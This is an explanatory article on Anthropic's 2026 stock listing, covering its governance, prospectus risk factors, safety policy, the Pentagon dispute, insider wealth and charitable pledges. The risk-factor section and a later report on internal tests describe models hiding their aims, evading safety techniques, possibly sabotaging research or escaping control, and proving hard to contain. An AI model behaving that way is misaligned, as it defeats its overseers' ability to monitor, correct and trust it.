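The family that controls The New York Times Company elects most of its directors through special shares, as Anthropic's trust does. Supporters defend both arrangements as protection for a purpose other than profit. But the family owns part of the newspaper company and can pass its stake to its children, whereas Anthropic's trustees own no part of Anthropic and choose successors from outside their families. The trustees therefore have less at stake personally, whether the share price rises or they make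 a bad decision.

### The objections and the defence

Investors mainly complain that they carry the financial risk but can't remove the people who make the decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that index funds and governance advocates have opposed such shares at other companies. Reuters cited Meta as a warning. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised them for years. Shareholders sometimes ask for more caution, so a company that can ignore them may miss useful warnings about harm.

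Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, objects to boards that can do great damage and are hard to remove. He was talking about Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept its power over the company's social mission after Unilever bought it. A dispute over selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory led several US states to withdraw almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the arrangement was "ill-considered" and that he had assumed no one would copy it. The comparison fits Anthropic's trust quite well, because the trustees don't bear the losses if their directors give up profit. But Anthropic warned investors of this in its prospectus, and its board must also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

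Another objection is secrecy. Four days before the public filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust operated under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might limit how the trustees choose directors. It's hard to defend withholding them from people who are supposed to rely on the trust, because the conditions for dismissing a trustee, unlike a trade secret about chips, would not help a competitor.

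Some people who care mainly about safety have the opposite worry from investors, that the trust is too weak because the founders and employees can overrule it. Both groups can be right, since a founder majority that resists public shareholders may also resist the trustees. Whether the founders' control makes Anthropic safer depends on their judgement, which outsiders have few ways to correct under this structure.

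Anthropic defends the founders' control by arguing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and need freedom from pressure for quick profits. It says it has restricted access to a powerful model for safety reasons and chosen not to build image and video generators, which it could have sold. It also acknowledges that its structure may lead to decisions that lower the share price. Supporters can point out that seven people share power at Anthropic, while Elon Musk controls SpaceX alone. This difference matters as long as the seven are willing to disagree. They have worked together since before they founded Anthropic, which makes the company stable but may make them less likely to challenge one another.

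Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by an average of about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

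These figures don't show that founder control causes high returns. Founders can demand extra votes when investors badly want to buy, so founder control may be most common at the most promising companies. Three years is also too short to test the usual worry that a founder's early good judgment won't last and shareholders won't be able to remove them. Few of the companies in Ritter's data had a legal duty to balance profit against a public purpose, or a trust that could elect most of the board.

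## What the prospectus says about AI danger

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and added that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Reuters had revealed in September that the warning was coming, and that Dario Amodei had already estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

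Risks fill 93 of the October filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Many of these risks, such as competition and regulation, appear in almost every prospectus. The warnings about AI itself range from past events to hypothetical ones.

| What Anthropic told investors | Status |
|---|---|
| Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims or behaviour | Has happened |
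| It failed to notice in time that its own research had sped up sharply | Has happened |
| Attackers have used AI to find security holes, write malware and avoid detection | Has happened |
| Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research | Happening now |
| Misbehaving models could undermine that research, plant flaws in future models or escape its control | Possible |
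| The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe | Possible |

The admission about research speed comes from the amended filing of 2 November. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that some models had improved sharply without staff noticing at the time. The rest comes from Nolan's account of the first filing. Anthropic is therefore assigning safety research to models that are getting better at hiding what they do. It told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline as a result".

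Anthropic also warned that it may put its mission before profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

This leeway can protect the public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered those doubts. But a company that expects AI to cure diseases can also describe almost any increase in sales as good for humanity.

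### How much a risk factor shows

Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a company clearly describes a risk that later comes true, investors will struggle to argue that the prospectus misled them. So lawyers prefer to list too many risks, and Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists are common.

Because a warning is so easy to include, it is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the event is. The word "could" fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as it fits Amodei's 10% to 25%. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so a warning about it is more useful as legal protection against claims over smaller disasters, such as a major cyberattack that used Claude.

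Statements about the past are better evidence than warnings about what may happen. If a bakery's oven has already caught fire twice, a warning that it "may" catch fire could itself mislead investors. An admission can also be flattering. Investors like fast progress, so Anthropic would have been taking a legal risk if it had invented the acceleration that it says it missed. A writer for the website The State of AI similarly argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for years, and even helped its brand, but that the company can be liable for what it writes in a prospectus.

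Some sceptics still see the warnings as advertising, because an AI capable of ending civilisation would also be capable of useful office work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent outcome. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, though Anthropic could also find it useful when selling shares.

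Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger quite a lot, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of making AI follow human intentions as fairly ordinary. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission and still sound as normal as possible. He says it also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everyone except investors, and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Much of the gap is due to the law, because a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares. A harm to outsiders therefore belongs in it mainly if it could cost the company money.

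### The passage added on 2 November

A week after its first public filing, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models, Rijo reported. The company has not concluded that any current model meets the definition, but it is still assessing the data.

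Press reports took the passage to be about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The definition Anthropic quoted is broader, because it also covers cases where progress speeds up dramatically while people still choose the experiments and approve each new model. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it does not expect to be able to let Claude build new generations safely without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. This is a forecast that Anthropic could revise.

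Crossing the line would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo. It apparently wouldn't require Anthropic to stop, because the company removed its commitment to pause from the policy in February. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. It is considering changes to the policy that would keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models. These changes may well make the rules stricter, but Hunt points out that Anthropic did not say what evidence its estimate was based on or when it would update the policy.

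The danger Anthropic described is that its models will improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. Anthropic also admitted that it was late to notice an earlier acceleration. This makes the danger worse, because a rule that applies once progress reaches a certain speed can't work if nobody notices that progress has reached it.

SEC staff may have asked for the passage, or Anthropic may have added it unprompted. The SEC's letters to the company, due to be published from mid-December, could show which happened.

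### Speeding up alone and slowing down together

Anthropic described its plan for AI research in June, three days after it sent the SEC its confidential draft. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That doesn't make research eight times faster, because much of the work is deciding what to try and waiting for results. At a possible later stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", AI systems would build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that closing the loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

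In the same publication, Anthropic recommended keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Fortune (2026) went beyond that wording when it reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Stokel-Walker (2026), *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported more accurately that Anthropic wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz found the same emphasis on coordination in the prospectus. Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it thinks other steps to slow AI down are useful only if the whole industry takes them.

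In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, does not include that commitment. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev.

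There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic stopped alone, many customers could move to OpenAI or Google within days, and one of the more cautious developers would lose money and influence while AI advanced almost as fast. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) is critical overall but accepts that commercial success helps Anthropic influence policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

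Every developer can make this argument, and then nobody stops. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that people who choose to build something this dangerous have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that they say force them to. CA23 understands Anthropic's plan as getting ahead, pausing, and using its lead for safety research, but argues that the lead will probably be less than a month. That is very little time for problems that researchers have worked on for years.

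Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model without waiting for the rest of the industry to do the same. But that shows only that the company will accept a delay that does little harm to its business.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic gave up government business by refusing to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. President Trump announced in February that he had ordered the whole federal government to give up Anthropic's products. Nolan reported that the Department of War (the Pentagon) had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

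Anthropic challenged the designations in court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is awkward for any developer that wants to keep control of its models for safety reasons, because the government can treat that control as a reason not to buy them.

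Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra protection in their contracts. There is little sign of this in the accounts so far, since revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Anthropic couldn't have known in February that it would grow so fast, so the refusal is still fairly strong evidence that it will risk losing business for some of its principles.

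But in the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause building more powerful models. It could have lost its whole business by keeping that commitment, whereas it lost one very large customer by keeping a limit on the use of its models.

### What employees fear

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reports that Coxon's claim that Anthropic believes AI "could kill all humans" within a decade alarmed people on Wall Street and in Washington, and might have complicated the IPO.

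According to So8res, when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked about this, Amodei said that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". That answer is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10% to 25%, unless Amodei does not consider a 10% chance high.

On 24 November, four days after the share sale closed, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that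 the company may slow down or hold back.

Axios' report doesn't specify how many employees "many" refers to, or when the tests took place. The timing could matter legally because Anthropic's prospectus described models operating outside its control as something that could happen. If its staff had seen serious cases before 18 November, buyers could argue that the prospectus presented a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic could answer that it had disclosed its models' growing skill at evading safety techniques.

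### Whether the listing weakens safety

People who think the listing makes Anthropic less safe usually point to quarterly results, staff who own shares, and computing contracts that only growth can pay for. All three could make managers reluctant to delay a profitable model.

Quarterly results are probably the least of these. Public shareholders can't remove the directors, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling more. Private investors also cared about growth. Nine months before the listing, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so competition and private money were already enough to produce the kind of change that critics expect from the stock market.

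Owning shares could make employees less or more willing to object to safety risks. An engineer who worries about a new model can now see every day how bad news affects her savings. Employees can also help the founders overrule the trust, so their incentives affect the company's governance as well as their own work. However, they owned shares long before the listing, and once they can sell, those who do can better afford to object or resign.

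The contracts are a much better argument, because a long delay could leave Anthropic paying for computers it wasn't earning money from. But Anthropic signed them before it sold the shares, and the cash from the sale made them easier to pay for, so the listing gives it more room to delay a model now. The danger is that it uses the money, and the prospect of selling more shares, to sign even larger contracts.

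On the other hand, a listed company has to publish accounts every quarter and can be sued over false statements. Without the share sale, the public might not have learned in November that Anthropic was close to its own threshold. But these rules cover what matters to investors, so Chakravorti's complaint will also apply to the quarterly reports. Fear of lawsuits can also make a company less frank, because vague warnings carry less legal risk than precise ones. That may be one reason Mowshowitz found the passages on extinction so brief.

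Supporters can also say, largely correctly, that Anthropic raised the money without giving hostile owners any real power. This protects the company from shareholder pressure whether it decides to slow down or speed up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their safeguards. Anthropic would face that pressure even if it had stayed private.

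## The wealth of founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders were worth about $20 billion each at the offer price, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees became millionaires. So far, the founders have turned just over 1% of their shares into cash, and employees could sell at most a tenth of theirs in the first weeks.

### The founders' shares

Each founder owned between 237 million and 241 million shares after the offering, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Startup founders rarely split their company so evenly. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the even split to a philosophy of internal pay parity. The table rounds each founder's stake to 240 million shares.

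| Moment | Share price | One founder | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private round, May 2026 | about $58 | $13.9 billion | $97 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $19.9 billion | $139 billion |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $23.3 billion | $163 billion |
| Lowest price, the following week | $73.85 | $17.7 billion | $124 billion |
| Close on 3 December | $121.04 | $29.0 billion | $203 billion |

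The first row is an estimate, but it fits the title of Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, published before the IPO. Each founder gains or loses $240 million on paper when the share price moves by $1.

Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and received about $279 million after the banks' discount but before tax, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026). A founder who lives in California and gave nothing to charity this year would owe about 37% of that in federal and state taxes on long-held investments and keep roughly $175 million.

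Anthropic disclosed the founders' planned sale on 10 November and fixed the price on the 18th, before anyone could trade the shares. This timing doesn't support the claim in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) that the founders were selling "amid the drama" of the falling price. Dario and Daniela Amodei's reports to the SEC appeared only after the price had begun to fall, which may have caused the confusion.

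Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) makes a better criticism, that the founders benefited from the excitement about the IPO while most of the public couldn't buy at their price. The rise from the $74 midpoint to $83 added about $30 million to each founder's sale. But each founder would have received another $128 million by waiting to sell the same shares at the 3 December price.

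The founders couldn't sell all their shares at that price. Together they own about 1.7 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion in the offering. Trying to sell them all at once would push the price down sharply, especially because other investors would wonder what the founders knew.

### What employees hold

Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to the filing cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The price averaged $2.91 for these options, so each was worth about $80 on average at the offer price. The other awards are probably mostly restricted stock units, which give free shares to employees who stay long enough.

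Together the options and awards were worth about $235 billion at $83 a share and covered roughly 16% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a similar total of $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. This average is probably too high, because some of the awards likely belong to people who have left. It also counts awards that employees may still have to earn.

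The average is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. The investment firm Hill estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 598 held at least $100 million. If so, the median employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Hill's figures come from a model, not from Anthropic's records, and CNBC more cautiously counted at least 400 people above $100 million. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's IPO left roughly 400 current and former employees with more than $100 million.

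Much of the difference in wealth between employees comes from when they joined. Shares worth $1 million in February 2026's private round were worth about $3 million at the offer price, while shares worth $1 million in May were worth about $1.4 million. Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and the IPO, but a share granted in March 2025 gained less because the company has since issued many new ones. The average exercise price of $2.91 suggests that most options date from much earlier, when the company was small.

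Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the combined wealth of founders and employees at $433 billion at the first close. The article's headline says that staff gained this "overnight", but the same shares and options were already worth around $260 billion at the May price. The article's later figure of about $350 billion, at a share price of $88, looks too low because the share price had fallen by 9%, which would reduce the total to roughly $390 billion.

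The financier Steve Rattner calculated that the $433 billion exceeded the wealth of the poorest third of Americans, partly because many of them have debts that cancel out what they own. The concentration is still extreme. Dario Amodei himself warned in January of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and compared the AI boom to the age of the oil tycoon John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune reached about 2% of the American economy. By the same measure, Anthropic's founders and employees together held about 1.4%.

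### One engineer's options, after tax

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco has 125,000 vested options with an exercise price of $2.91. At the first day's closing price, they are worth $11.8 million, close to what Hill's estimates imply for the median employee. She exercises a tenth of them that day and sells the shares at $97.17.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale of 12,500 shares | $1,215,000 |
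| Cost of buying them at $2.91 | −$36,000 |
| Income and Medicare taxes, about 53% of the gain | −$620,000 |
| **Cash left** | **$558,000** |

Employees are taxed at a higher rate than the founders because the law treats the gain on most employee options as pay. The calculation uses the top federal rate of 37%, California's 13.3% and 2.35% for Medicare, so someone with a lower income would keep a little more.

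She now has less than 5% of her paper wealth in cash. After Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, she can sell another 35% of her original holding. She would keep about $2.4 million after tax if she sold at $121 a share, or about $1.2 million at $60.

Restricted stock units can be riskier. An employee owes tax on the shares' value when she receives them, even if she can't sell them yet. On 1,000 shares received at $97.17, she would owe about $51,000. If the price fell to $51 before she could sell, the tax would equal the shares' entire value. Companies usually reduce this risk by keeping some of the shares and paying the tax for the employee.

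Founders and employees who keep their shares can also lose money if the price falls, even when tax isn't a problem. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public in the spring of 2026, and its shares had fallen sharply six months later. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that employees who kept their shares lost money along with the investors.

### When insiders may sell

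In August Anthropic was considering letting existing shareholders sell in the IPO but restricting their later sales for longer than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Ultimately, only the founders sold in the offering, and other shareholders can sell later on a set schedule. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that could be issued through options, awards and convertible notes. The dates and totals below come mainly from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

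| Date | Shares freed | Who may sell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders: 10% of their holdings |
| 15 December | 303 million | Investors; the larger ones may sell 1.8% of their shares |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Holders of Class A and Class N shares |
| 19 January | 353 million | Not specified |
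| 2 February | 353 million | Not specified |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Includes another 35% of employees' holdings |
| After the first-quarter results, around mid-May | About 480 million from the founders alone | The founders: up to 29% of their shares |

More shares become free about every two weeks after each later earnings report, until none are left under lock-up.

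If 315 million shares are 10% of what staff and the others in that group hold, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares. Another 35% would be 1.1 billion, almost two-thirds of the shares that become free to sell after the 2026 results. Most employees will then be able to raise a large amount of cash for the first time.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees sold shares on the first day. Investors traded 857 million shares, so even if staff had sold all 315 million, their sales would have made up a little over a third of the trading. Novaknown found that, as of 26 November, none of the eight officers and directors who must report their trades had reported a sale on the exchange. One of them, Chris Liddell, bought about $5 million of shares at the offer price.

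Michael Kramer, an investment manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the extra shares to put downward pressure on the price. More supply usually does, but the dates are public, so traders can allow for them in advance. Many holders may also not want to sell, and Amazon and Google have business reasons to keep large stakes. The shares rose by more than a third in the two weeks after Kramer's article, although the first date on which investors could sell had not yet arrived.

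Novaknown complains that index funds must buy before insiders can sell. This was true of funds that track MSCI's indexes, which added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, a day when the shares rose almost 16%. It won't be true of Nasdaq-100 funds, because investors can start selling on 15 December, six days before Anthropic joins that index. At the price on 3 December, the shares freed for sale that day are worth about $37 billion, three times the highest estimate of what Nasdaq-100 funds will buy.

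### Early investors and the FTX estate

David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, called the IPO a "cashout for Wall Street", Cameron reported. This is wrong about the offering itself, because outside investors sold nothing in it and the founders' shares made up only about 2% of the total. But the listing gave investors a way to sell later, and many have large gains on paper.

Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $435 million and had a stake worth about $7 billion, 16 times as much. Iconiq invested more than $6 billion from 2025 onwards and had a stake worth over $26 billion. Amazon's gain was much larger, at about 22 times the $13 billion it invested, including its remaining notes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors and that no venture firm owns over 5%.

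Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Investors in that round paid less per share than later investors, so those who kept their shares have almost certainly made a higher return than Sound Ventures. Tallinn's gain is hard to work out because a prospectus has to name outside shareholders only if they own more than 5%.

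The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, had bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. If the estate had kept the stake, its share of the company would have shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares. A stake reduced to 2.5%, for example, would have been worth about $37 billion at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is 28 times what the estate received.

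The estate still had good reason to sell. It owed money to customers who had already waited more than a year, and keeping the shares would have meant risking their money on a young company with large losses.

### San Francisco, state taxes and staff who may leave

Most claims about the local effects are still forecasts. Before the IPO, Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* predicted a possible windfall for private jet companies and San Francisco's estate agents. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* also expected a wave of wealth in the city, but noted that some employees had already sold some shares privately. Some of the effect on house prices may therefore have come before the listing.

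Property records can't show much yet, because employees could first sell shares on the exchange on 19 November and buying a house usually takes weeks. The forecast is plausible, though. Only a few thousand homes sell in San Francisco each year, so a few hundred extra buyers with millions to spend could raise prices noticeably. The larger effect would probably come after the 2026 results, when employees can sell many more shares.

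The founders' sale would bring California about $260 million in tax if all seven live there. The state would collect up to about $4 billion more if employees all lived there and sold every share they were allowed to on the first day, at the closing price. That is a few per cent of its yearly income tax revenue. The real amount is probably lower, since many employees will have kept their shares and some live elsewhere. Taxes on restricted stock units could add to it even when employees sell nothing.

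Some employees may leave now that they no longer need a salary. The lock-up gives them little reason to stay, because it applies to former employees too. Awards they haven't yet earned are a stronger reason, but an engineer who already has $50 million may not wait three years for another $5 million. Replacing her could be expensive, because a new recruit can't expect shares bought at today's price to rise 30-fold.

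The money also makes it harder for Anthropic to judge why people apply. The company tries to hire people who care more about the work than the pay, and Fortune reported in August that Anthropic was worried about applicants who put money first. A good coach can teach an applicant to sound committed to AI safety. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview-coaching company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that it makes sense to spend a few thousand dollars on coaching if "your salary goes up by $200,000".

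## The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledge

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have set aside or promised about 3 billion shares for charitable and public purposes. At the offer price, these shares were worth about $250 billion, roughly three times the endowment of the Gates Foundation. Hardly any of this money has reached a charity yet. The largest part is the founders' pledge, which they can legally withdraw.

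The employee figures below come from a TechCrunch estimate, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, breaks down.

| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 (3 December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Founders' pledge | 1,352 million | $112 billion | $164 billion |
| Employees' pledges | About 242 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
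| Anthropic's match of those pledges | About 558 million | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Total | About 3 billion | About $250 billion | About $363 billion |

The total is about 17% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares. Anthropic puts it at roughly 20%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), so employees may have pledged more than TechCrunch estimated.

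### A fund that Anthropic owns

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, eight days before it published its prospectus. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, and contributed 846.8 million non-voting Class N shares to it, equal to 5% of the fully diluted total at the end of June.

A private foundation in the United States must pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year and publish its grants, and its donors can't take their money back. None of these rules applies to an LLC. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It mentions large donations to ordinary nonprofits and payments to "specific populations", and suggests that the fund could help workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political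 donations, in the US or abroad.

Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money when it asked shareholders to approve the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A month later, it still had not announced when the fund would start paying out but promised more details in the coming months, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Anthropic's board has final authority over the fund until the company gives that authority to someone else. The directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could therefore decide on the grants, but the founders manage the company and will probably strongly influence what the board considers.

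The owner of an LLC can usually direct its spending, rewrite its rules and take assets back out, unless it has signed away those rights. Anthropic could still sign them away, for example by letting an outside committee veto withdrawals. Without such a limit, the fund is closer to a budget for good causes than to an endowment. While Anthropic owns the fund, the fund's shares are in effect the company's claim on itself. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

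Anthropic hasn't said when the fund may sell its shares. The fund's stake equals three-quarters of the shares in the public offering, so selling it without pushing down the price would probably take years. The fund could also give shares to an independent charity, which would usually receive the voting rights attached to them.

For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund. Canelakes wrote that TechCrunch had reported the baseline as the $83 offer price, so the first step would come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's shares appear to have closed slightly above that on 4 December, although the company may require the price to stay there for longer. Two per cent would be about 360 million shares, worth some $45 billion. An investor whose shares had risen from $1,000 to $1,500 would eventually give up about $30 of the gain.

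In *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit*, Prior (2026) called the fund the largest commitment of charitable capital ever, but based this on a rumoured company value of $2.2 trillion. At the offer price, the fund was slightly smaller than the Gates Foundation's endowment, which was about $77 billion at the end of 2024. The foundation also spreads its money over many investments and gives away about $9 billion a year.

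The OpenAI Foundation is larger than either. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) puts its stake in OpenAI at 26%, worth about $130 billion. That valuation seems out of date. At the $852 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) gave for OpenAI in June, the stake would be worth $222 billion, three times as much as Anthropic's fund at the offer price.

Faisal reported that Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. Both hold shares in an AI company for the public's benefit, but Anthropic's board controls its fund, while the OpenAI Foundation is a separate nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board.

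### The founders' 80%

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give 80% of their personal Anthropic shares to "philanthropic causes". Dario Amodei described the pledge in his January essay and argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic effects, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price, a founder who fulfilled the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion and a say over the founders' controlling votes.

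In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. No charity could sue a founder who changed their mind. The founders haven't set a deadline or named recipients, and they may give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when they contribute, can't take the money back, and later recommends which charities should receive it.

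Some press reports describe the pledge as 80% of the founders' wealth rather than 80% of their Anthropic shares. The two amounts are nearly the same today, but they could differ if a founder sells shares and invests the money elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the pledge covers the shares that the founders sold in the IPO.

The founders' lock-up will delay large gifts of shares. It starts to loosen in May 2027 and ends by November 2027. The founders can already give cash from the shares they sold in the offering. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one of them will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

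Very rich people often fall short of such promises. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, found in 2025 that of the 22 American signatories who had died, only eight had kept the pledge. Laura and John Arnold were the only original signatories still alive who it found had done so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

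Many of the others gave away billions, but their fortunes grew faster than their donations. The Anthropic founders would find it harder to use this excuse, because they promised a share of their stock instead of a share of their total wealth. A founder with 240 million shares has to give away 192 million, whatever the share price. The public can also check some of their progress, since Dario and Daniela Amodei must report gifts of shares to the SEC. But the pledge has no deadline, so a founder can put off giving for decades without formally breaking it. Given the others' record, charities would be unwise to count on anything near the full $112 billion.

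### Three shares for one

Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity. It gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, according to plan documents cited by Canelakes. About half of employees take part.

If an engineer who joined early gives 100 shares worth $8,300, Anthropic adds 300 Class N shares, and her chosen charities get $33,200. If she sold her 100 shares instead, she might keep about $5,200 after long-term capital gains tax. The charities gain more than $6 for each dollar she gives up, so keeping the shares is expensive for someone who wants to give eventually.

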